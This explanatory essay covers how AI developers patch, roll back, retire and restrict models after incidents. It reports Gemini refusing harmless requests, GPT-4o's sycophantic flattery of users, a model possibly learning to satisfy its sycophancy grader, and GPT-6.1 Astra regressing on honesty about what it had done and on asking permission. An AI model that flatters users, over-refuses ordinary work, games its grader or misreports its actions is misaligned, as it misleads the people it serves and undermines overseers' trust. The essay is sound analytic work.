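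A filter can block too much and too little in the same product. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) described a user who got no results when he searched his own photos for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints". Searching for "hemp" found the pictures, and "beer" worked normally. The user said cannabis was legal where he lived. Blocking "joints" could also stop a carpenter from finding pictures of his woodwork. Android Authority suspected that Google was applying its chatbot's safety filters to photo searches, though this wouldn't explain why the older search without the chatbot failed too.

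### Sources that bring the harm back

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and can repeat what they find. xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. xAI had deleted the instructions behind the original posts, but news coverage of the posts was already online.

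A developer can respond by removing a page from the search index, ranking it lower or telling the model to ignore it. xAI chose the last option. In new instructions recorded by Willison (2025), it told Grok that for questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and that Grok should avoid searching there. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably to cover users who told Grok to search anyway. The Grok 4 prompt in *Don't Change My View* also contains a rule to reject any vulgar earlier posts by Grok that appear in search results.

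These rules may exclude too much. Someone who wants to know what Grok did in July 2025 needs the news reports that Grok is instructed to distrust. The rules also cover only one subject, so Grok could still find online and repeat a false and insulting story about a private person.

### Retraining

Retraining can fix the cause of a problem, but it's slow and the result is hard to predict. In mid-July 2025, xAI said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. Until then, the company relied on changes to the prompt.

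Better training also requires better data, and collecting that data can do harm. The New York Times reports that in 2019 Google tried to improve face recognition on Android phones by adding people with dark skin to its data. The contractors it hired to collect face scans reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called this "very disturbing".

Retraining, like filtering, can suppress too much or too little. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse antisemitic requests using only hostile examples, the chatbot may learn to avoid any question about Jews. If all the examples are in English, the old behaviour may persist in Polish. Because training adjusts many parameters at once, it can also change answers on subjects unrelated to the incident.

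### Checking a patch

A regression test repeats the conditions of an old fault after every change to check whether the fault has returned. For Google Photos, the test would include Alciné's pictures, if he agreed, and many others like them. For Grok, it would need whole threads, because the July instructions made its replies depend on earlier posts. It would also have to run on the complete system, since a test of the model alone would have missed instructions that other code added.

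Chatbots' answers vary, so one good answer is weak evidence that a patch has worked. The 3/p rule for finding rare outputs applies here too. The tester needs about 60 trials without the fault to be reasonably sure that it appears in no more than 5% of replies, and about 600 if the patch is supposed to bring the rate down to 0.5%.

The exact inputs from the incident aren't enough, because staff may have written the patch around them. Testers should also try cases that the people writing the patch haven't seen:

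- **Other words.** After blocking "gorilla", check "ape", "animal" and "mammal", in every language the product supports. The iPhone label that Kayser-Bril investigated was in German.
- **Small changes to the input.** Lighten or darken the skin in a picture and leave everything else alone. Swap a Jewish surname for an Irish one.
- **Other groups.** A patch for one group may not help another. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), two commercial image labellers applied the label "Child" more often to people with Down syndrome than to a comparison group with a similar number of children. No test built from Alciné's photographs would find that.
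- **Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.** Ask for photos of a real gorilla, or for an explanation of an antisemitic meme. The number of refusals shows what the patch costs.

Refusals need separate counts for each subject and group, because a small overall increase can hide a large one for a single group. Suppose a new filter raises a chatbot's overall refusal rate from 1% to 1.2%. If the entire increase comes from questions about Jewish life, which make up 2% of its traffic, the refusal rate for those questions has gone from 1% to 11%, and the filter now shuts out some of the people it was meant to protect.

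Averages can hide such changes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared the answers of Grok 3 in February 2026 with those of Grok 4.3 in July. The two models differed in whom they answered and in what they said about abortion, but the average didn't show the change when the study scored each refusal as a neutral 5. The study couldn't establish whether xAI had intended the change, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old version and running the same tests on both.

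Testing should continue after the patch goes live, because users will try wordings that the testers did not. In August 2025, a month after xAI's repairs, X briefly suspended Grok again over "inappropriate posts" (Gizmodo, 2025). Grok gave conflicting explanations, so it isn't clear whether the July problem had come back or a new one had appeared.

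## Returning to an earlier version of a model

If a patch fails, or the fault is in the model itself, a developer can return to the previous version. This is faster than retraining because the older version already exists, and people have used it long enough to expose many of its faults.

### What a rollback requires

A developer can return to an earlier version of a model only if it has kept that version, along with the system prompt, filters and settings used with it. Settings are easy to lose track of. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on January 10, 2026, the company shortened the time a ChatGPT model spent reasoning under two settings and accidentally shortened it under a third. It restored the third setting 25 days later. Comparing the live settings with a saved copy would have exposed the mistake.

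Companies that build products on someone else's model depend on the developer to keep old versions. OpenAI offered them dated copies of GPT-4o that never changed, as well as "chatgpt-4o-latest", which followed the version in ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that the newest dated copy was from November 2024, although OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to add that month's improvements to a dated version. A company that disliked a later change to "chatgpt-4o-latest" could go back only to the November 2024 copy.

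A rollback also needs a trigger. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags after an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. OpenAI rolled it back less than a week after release and did not say what kind of content caused the flags. This trigger worked because OpenAI already had a classifier for the problem.

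Somebody must have the authority to order the rollback, even on a weekend and even if the team that built the update objects. Staff move users to the older version in stages, perhaps 1% of traffic, then 10%, then the rest, and watch for failures at each stage. They also have to check that the older version works with the rest of the product, which may have changed since that version was replaced. For example, the current system prompt may have been written for the newer model, or a new button in the app may send requests in a format the older model wasn't trained to handle.

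### OpenAI's flattering update

The best-documented rollback of a chatbot took place in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

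Some invented numbers can illustrate how harmless changes add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on ratings, the total reward is

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × ratings

| Weight on ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
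| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the flattering answer once more than one third of the weight is on signals that favour agreeable answers. If two changes each shift 20% of the weight towards those signals, each passes when tested alone, but together they train the model to flatter.

OpenAI's offline tests of the combined update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, so they had no score to support their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The software developer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting tests and ratings over the experts.

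*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the winning candidate HH. Users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise people, and set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

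OpenAI gives a different account, saying that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. If the newspaper's sources are right, some employees had identified the problem before release. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

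After the release, users began to post examples. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished the release |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Watched usage and feedback, and concluded on Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should |
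| Late on Sunday, April 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | Began the rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Announced the rollback in its release notes |

OpenAI could not rely on the new prompt alone because, as its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges, system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does. The company says the rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

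### Why users preferred it

A model can flatter people without losing points on tests of mathematics and programming, because those tests have correct answers, unlike questions such as whether to apologise to a sister.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both the flattery and its effects. They gave 11 leading models about 11,600 requests, ranging from ordinary questions about life to descriptions of lying or forging a signature. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

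The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Participants received either a sycophantic answer or one that did not simply take their side. They then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
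| Imagined conflict, with answers in a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | Up 62% | Down 28% |
| Imagined conflict, with answers said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | Up 43% | Down 21% |
| Real conflict from the participant's past, discussed in a live chat | 800 | Up 25% | Down 10% |

Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic answers and were more inclined to use the model again. Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly changed the flattery's effect, so a patch that only made a chatbot sound less gushing would probably not help much. The experiments recorded what people intended to do after one exchange, but the researchers did not check whether they later apologised. In the third experiment, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some of the participants who became more confident may have been right.

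Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people as before. They were also almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

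These effects are small, and the social satisfaction result came from an exploratory measure. The researchers had instructed their chatbots to behave in set ways, so the study doesn't measure what HH did to its users. It does suggest that flattery can do harm that people don't attribute to the chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to.

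An A/B test based on ratings and return visits would count all of this as success. Return visits are an especially doubtful measure. When OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ChatGPT's effects on its users, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the heaviest users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use chatbots more, but either way, daily use is poor evidence that a product is doing someone good.

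The participants in an A/B test also can't see the answers that other participants get. A person whose business idea ChatGPT calls brilliant may believe it until she learns that it also praised the idea of a soggy cereal cafe. This may be why a version that did well with a small group attracted so much ridicule once everyone had it.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI published two lists of improvements, first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in its longer account of May 2. It promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert impressions, and block launches over behaviour such as deception or a bad personality, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers, training that gave more weight to long-term satisfaction, more control for users, and fuller notes on each update, including its known limitations.

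OpenAI introduced tests for sycophancy. In August 2025 it reported that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on its offline test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. It also measured sycophancy in answers from early A/B tests and found that it was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. A/B tests, which had favoured HH, could therefore detect sycophancy once OpenAI measured it. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. If the same grader produced the test results, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader.

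The new tests did not yet cover closely related harms when OpenAI launched the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusions or mania. On these tests, the August version gave acceptable answers in 51% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27% of the mental-health cases, while the October update scored 98% and 93%. OpenAI had built the tests around cases its models handled badly, so the low scores don't show how often the August version failed in ordinary conversations. But they do show that OpenAI released a less flattering model without measuring some of the dangers it had learned about from the earlier problems with flattery.

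The promise to block launches has had at least one public result. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model had become worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. Deception was on the May 2025 list. OpenAI is not publicly known to have cancelled a model for being too flattering.

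OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about communication. Its release notes now include even slight changes of tone, such as a March 2026 update to reduce phrases like "You'll never believe…". Two entries from June 2025 list limitations, but the 2026 entries up to August have no limitations section. The notes also don't mention an alpha phase, though OpenAI could have run one without announcing it.

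Users did get more control, including a choice of personalities. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now gives more weight to their long-term interests. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That target doesn't require flattery, but it rewards the behaviour that had made HH look good.

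### Faults in the older version

OpenAI restored a version from late March, which employees called GG, and described it as "more balanced". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic, and GG was one of them. In March, before HH existed, he had also received odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

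A common difficulty with rollbacks is that an older version may have a milder form of the same fault, and going back far enough to avoid it means giving up more improvements. The developer should at least run any test prompted by the incident on the older versions before choosing one. OpenAI was still developing its tests for sycophancy, so it had no ready way to measure how much better GG was than HH. GPT-4o's score from August was nearly three times that of the model that replaced it, which suggests that a good deal of flattery remained.

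The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how many of the people would have become ill anyway, or which version was responsible. But they are a reason not to consider an incident over once the rollback is complete.

### Users who want to keep a model

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed it for most users. This was an upgrade rather than a rollback, but it showed how people can react when a company removes a model they are used to. A student told OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning". Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users.

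*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that August. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, such as seeing it as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, mostly for work. Some users were angrier about the lack of choice than about the new model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users thought.

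Some people see the attachment itself as a danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its removal. On this view, loud protests are a sign that the company should have acted sooner. The posts about work suggest a simpler explanation for some of the anger, since people also complain when a company discontinues a word processor they know well. A developer can't tell from the volume of protest which explanation applies, and both may apply to the same person.

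OpenAI also tried to limit the risk while keeping the model. In September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations were therefore losing it during those conversations. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts about GPT-4o from August 2025 to March 2026, describes how such changes became part of the dispute.

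OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more of the warmth people had missed. If that is a share of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, it equals 800,000 people. The percentage also understates demand, because people on free accounts could not choose GPT-4o.

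Even then, GPT-4o remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were preparing their own replacements before the deadline.

Longer notice gives people time to adapt. Later in 2026, OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before retiring another model, o3. But a developer removing a version because it harms people can't wait three months. It does better to act before users become attached to it. HH was in general use for only a few days, and its most vocal users welcomed its removal. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Rolling HH back after several months would probably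 have met with more resistance.

### Copies and answers that remain

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because the model ran on servers OpenAI controlled. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, because it published their weights (parameters) in August 2025 for others to run and customise. If one of these models turned out to demean a group of people, OpenAI could release a corrected version and ask hosting companies to switch to it, but it couldn't delete or even count the copies on other people's computers. The people who protested against GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 would have welcomed this permanence, because nobody could have taken the model away from them if its weights had been published.

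A rollback also does not correct the answers a model has already given. If someone quit her job in April 2025 because ChatGPT had called her business plan brilliant, restoring GG would not have undone that decision. Neither of OpenAI's statements about the episode mentions contacting people who had asked for advice during those days.

A withdrawn model's answers can influence the restored model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it moved existing conversations to newer models. If a developer moves conversations to the restored model after a rollback, the earlier flattering answers will be part of that model's input, and it may continue in the same tone. The thumbs-up ratings that users gave those answers also stay in the developer's records, and a later model can learn to flatter from them unless staff exclude them from its training data.

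Pictures spread further than conversations do. If someone sends his friends a sexual image of a colleague, they will still have it after the developer replaces the model that made it.

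## Restricting, pausing and withdrawing a feature

Developers often limit or switch off a feature that makes harmful pictures before they know how to fix it, because they can't take back pictures that have already spread. But a limit that satisfies users or regulators can do very little for the people in the pictures, who may never have used the product.

### Ways to limit a feature

Suppose a man asks an image generator to turn a female colleague's holiday photo into a sexual picture. The company can limit the feature in several ways without shutting it down, but some would protect her much more than others.

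The company could reserve the feature for paying users. Fewer people could then make such a picture, and payment records would make them easier to trace. But if 1,000 people know her and 5% of them subscribe, 50 can still make the picture, and only one of them needs to. The company would also earn money from the feature that produces the pictures.

An adults-only rule protects children who use the product, but it doesn't protect a child whose photo an adult uploads, or the woman, because the man is an adult.

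A company can also block the feature in countries where such pictures are illegal, but the block applies only to users in those countries. If the company blocks the feature in Britain, someone abroad can still edit a British woman's photo and post it where her friends will see it.

Blocking a type of content, such as sexual images of real people, protects those people wherever the user lives and whether or not the user pays. The block works only if the software detects the request, and a user who asks for a very small swimsuit instead of nudity may get past it. A ban on all pictures of people is harder to evade, but it also stops a teacher from illustrating a worksheet with them.

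Only a consent rule leaves the decision to the person pictured. The feature has to be off until she turns it on, since she can't opt out of something she has never heard of. Such a rule is hard to apply. A company can ask the owner of an account, but her photos show friends and relatives who may not have accounts. If a user uploads a photo from his phone, the company has to work out who is in it, which could mean running face recognition on everybody. Also, someone who lets her friends add a silly hat to her picture hasn't agreed to every other edit.

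A company may apply any of these limits to only one route to the model. If it restricts the feature on its social network but not in its separate app, people can make the picture in the app and post it on the network.

### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. Because Gemini had users all over the world, Google had also tuned it to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players.

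The tuning did not exempt requests where variety made no sense. Gemini drew Nazi-era soldiers as ethnically diverse, and users complained. Raghavan also said that the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google had not meant it to refuse pictures of any particular group.

Those two faults would have made a quick patch risky. If Google had instructed the model to be more careful about ethnicity, the model might have refused even more requests like "a Black teacher in a classroom", which Raghavan gave as an example of a request it should follow.

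On February 22, Google said it was working on the problem and would stop Gemini from generating images of people in the meantime, according to The Star's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024). Gemini could still draw other subjects. The harm was representational, because showing people of colour in Nazi uniforms misrepresents both the perpetrators and the people they persecuted. Consent was not an issue, since the soldiers were imaginary. Pausing all images of people stopped the harm completely.

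Google had promised an improved version "soon", but it took six months. In late August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users in English. Google said it had improved the technology and its test sets, written clear product principles and carried out red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs. 9to5Google quotes Google's list of what remained off limits: photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

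Here, limiting the feature to paying users worked as a staged release, and the ban on identifiable people protected those outside that group.

### Grok's sexualised edits

Grok could edit a photo of a real person from a short written request. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked it to undress people. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that they used ordinary internet photos of people, including women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that some edits put children in sexual poses or showed them being physically hurt. She argues that xAI had removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

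Because the edits circulated openly on X, outsiders could study them. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. So about 43% of all the images showed people in minimal attire who appeared to be women. AI Forensics could not tell from the images how many of these women had agreed to the edit, and the percentages don't give a total number of pictures.

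Vergnolle cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. The Center extrapolated from a sample, so the number is better read as an estimate than as a minimum. Even if it were several times too high, thousands of such images would have appeared on X.

X first responded by threatening to punish users, and it left the feature on. In early January, its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Punishing users may be fair, but it happens after the picture exists.

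On January 9, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, who could still use it to digitally undress strangers. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X said the following week that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this was illegal. By January 15, X had told Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, that it had measures to prevent people from using the Grok account to create intimate images.

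The last of these limits could help the people in the pictures most, because it restricted what Grok would make and applied to more than one group of users. But it was a limit on the Grok account on X. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current British law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots, so Ofcom may be unable to act on a picture that someone makes in a separate app and shares privately.

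### What regulators have done about Grok

Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. When X later announced its new measures, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. The UK Information Commissioner's Office began its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

Nine months later, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on October 14, explains that the regulator had narrowed the case. Ofcom had found that, in certain circumstances, users who had not proved they were adults could see pornography on X. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom set aside its questions about children's access to harmful content to concentrate on X's duties concerning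 illegal content.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

The European Commission is also investigating under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle writes that the case was still undecided on December 3, 2026. X had published three annual risk reports, and none mentioned Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely connected to it.

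The investigations may still have had some effect, since X announced its strongest limits within days of Ofcom opening its case. But the British government and campaigners were also putting pressure on X, so the timing doesn't show what persuaded it. A ruling at the end of the year would have come too late to prevent the harm to people whose photos were circulating in January.

### Meta's Muse Image

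Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, in its Meta AI chatbot on July 7, 2026. The feature that used public Instagram accounts launched with it and was on by default.

The actor Hannah Einbinder criticised the feature on Instagram and urged people to switch it off. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, did the same on July 9. The next day Meta said the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. The Straits Times quotes Meta's explanation that it had wanted to give people control over whether others could use their public content.

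Meta could have kept the feature and made it opt-in, which would have met the union's demand for consent first. Users could then have made pictures only from the accounts of people who had agreed, and if few had agreed, the feature would have had little use. Features that rely on other people's pictures are probably worth offering only if the company uses those pictures without asking.

Removing the feature took away an easy source of pictures, but Muse Image could also use uploaded photos. Unless Meta blocked uploads too, a user could still save a woman's Instagram picture and upload it himself.

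### AI pictures in Google Earth

On July 30, 2026, Google added a "create image" button to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a real place and ask the company's Nano Banana 2 model to alter the view. Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)* suggests turning an empty lot into a park, adding bike lanes to a street or putting a small solar farm on a hillside.

Researchers who use satellite pictures to check news reports objected within hours. *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes using the feature to add a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Reporters from the news agency AFP made fake images of an explosion in Paris, a bomb crater in Russia, a nuclear site in Iran and a suspicious warehouse full of vans in Georgia, a US state where Donald Trump has falsely alleged election fraud. A fake like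 the warehouse image could direct anger at people who work in the real building.

Google at first defended the feature, saying that it blocked harmful topics and that the images carried an invisible watermark, SynthID, which anyone could check with Google's Gemini or Lens tools. The fakes showed that the topic filter caught little. According to the Federation's article, researchers also quickly disproved the watermark claim, and a casual viewer wouldn't bother to check the watermark anyway.

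On July 31, Google removed the button while it worked on "stronger guardrails", according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). Google called this a rollback, but it was a withdrawal because the feature had no earlier version to return to. The company said people had been sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules. It also noted that the fakes had never appeared to others in the main Google Earth view, as reported in Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). That is only a partial defence, since people misled by a fake are likely to see it as a screenshot elsewhere.

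Critics sometimes overstated the damage too. After about a day, one account quoted by Axios called the harm to the credibility of satellite imagery "immediate" and "catastrophic". Convincing fakes already existed. AFP mentions an altered satellite picture, showing a destroyed American base, that drew millions of views early in the US war with Iran. Removing the button made fakes harder to produce and stopped Google Earth from supplying them, but people could still make them with other tools.

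Android Authority (2026) reported that Google planned to bring the feature back with stricter safeguards.

### From release to withdrawal

| Feature | Start | Restriction or withdrawal | Time taken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | Early February 2024 | Off on February 22, 2024 | About three weeks | Late August 2024, for paying users first |
| Grok's edits of real people | Common by December 25, 2025 | Paying users only from January 9, 2026; limits on undressing by January 15 | About two weeks to the first limit and three to the later ones | Never fully withdrawn |
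| Muse Image's use of public Instagram accounts | July 7, 2026 | Dropped on July 10, 2026 | Three days | None announced |
| Google Earth's "create image" | July 30, 2026 | Off on July 31, 2026 | One day | Planned, with stricter safeguards |

The time for Grok starts with the earliest posts that AI Forensics studied, so the real delay was probably longer. The other times start at release, although a fault may take a while to appear.

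The two fastest withdrawals were of features only days old, which few people could have come to depend on. Meta and Google also had little to investigate, since anyone could see Meta's default setting and a reporter could test Google's filter in an afternoon. Neither explanation fits Grok, whose faults were just as easy to see. X evidently preferred to keep the feature and narrow it.

### What 9,705 incident entries show

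Four famous cases can't show how often companies restrict or withdraw a system. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader pattern in 9,705 entries from three collections of incidents: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, an independent repository. They took one news article for each entry.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed what anyone had done in response to the incident. It found no response in 2,803 articles. It then sorted the remaining records into 32 types of response, with up to five types per record. A formatting fault removed nine records, which left 6,893.

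| Type of response | Share of classified records |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Each range shows the lowest and highest shares among the three collections. The shares exclude articles in which the model found no response. When those articles are included, companies or others restricted or withdrew a system in roughly 14–18% of all 9,705 entries.

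The researchers had another model check 375 of the extracted statements against the original articles, and it judged 87% of them faithful. To check the labels, two people labelled 300 records without seeing GPT-5-mini's answers. GPT-5-mini agreed with each person more closely than the two agreed with each other. Its labels are therefore about as good as a person's, but the two people's disagreements also show how much judgment the task involves.

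Some of the labels are odd. One article said that OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT answers personal questions and added reminders to take breaks, and the model labelled this a restriction. In another record, about a man whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer, the restriction was Apple's suspension of a different product. Neither of the two records about the technology site CNET got the label, although CNET had paused its AI-written articles after finding errors in them. The model had only the names of the 32 types, not the researchers' definitions.

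Press coverage also biases the study toward lawsuits and fines, which are public, because a company may retrain a model or tighten a filter without telling anyone. The study counts announcements as well as completed actions, so a promise to switch off a feature counts the same as switching it off. It doesn't measure whether any response reduced harm.

The figure for denial is probably too low. A journalist can quote a company that rejects a complaint, but silence or delay rarely leads to an article. A company can also act while denying that it did anything wrong. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there but said it believed it complied with the law.

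### Why another study found more withdrawals

Mumtaz and colleagues studied 480 incidents and found that 57.5% involved a recall, suspension or removal, more than twice the share that Popchanovska and colleagues found. Both studies used the AI Incident Database, so the source of the incidents can't explain the whole gap.

Much of the difference probably comes from which incidents each study included. Mumtaz and colleagues left out misuse and scams, so most of their cases involved an organisation whose own system had failed and that could switch it off. The larger study includes incidents in which courts fined lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and nobody withdrew a product. Suppose organisations withdraw half of their own systems that fail, and these failures make up 40% of all incidents. If withdrawals are rare in the rest, the share of incidents that end in withdrawal would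 be 50% in a sample like that of Mumtaz and colleagues and about 20% among all incidents.

Their methods differ too. The keyword search by Mumtaz and colleagues could count other suspensions as withdrawals, while Popchanovska and colleagues read only one article per incident, usually the first that the collection linked to. For example, an article from July 30 about Google Earth would not mention a withdrawal, because Google acted the next day. So the higher figure is probably too high for the incidents it covers, and the lower one leaves out withdrawals that came after the first report.

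### When to switch off first and investigate later

A developer that receives a serious complaint about a feature has to act before it knows whether the complaint is right. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. Leaving the feature on then does, on average, a fifth of the daily harm that the complaint describes, while pausing it loses the feature's daily benefit. Pausing is better if the harm described is more than five times as large as the benefit.

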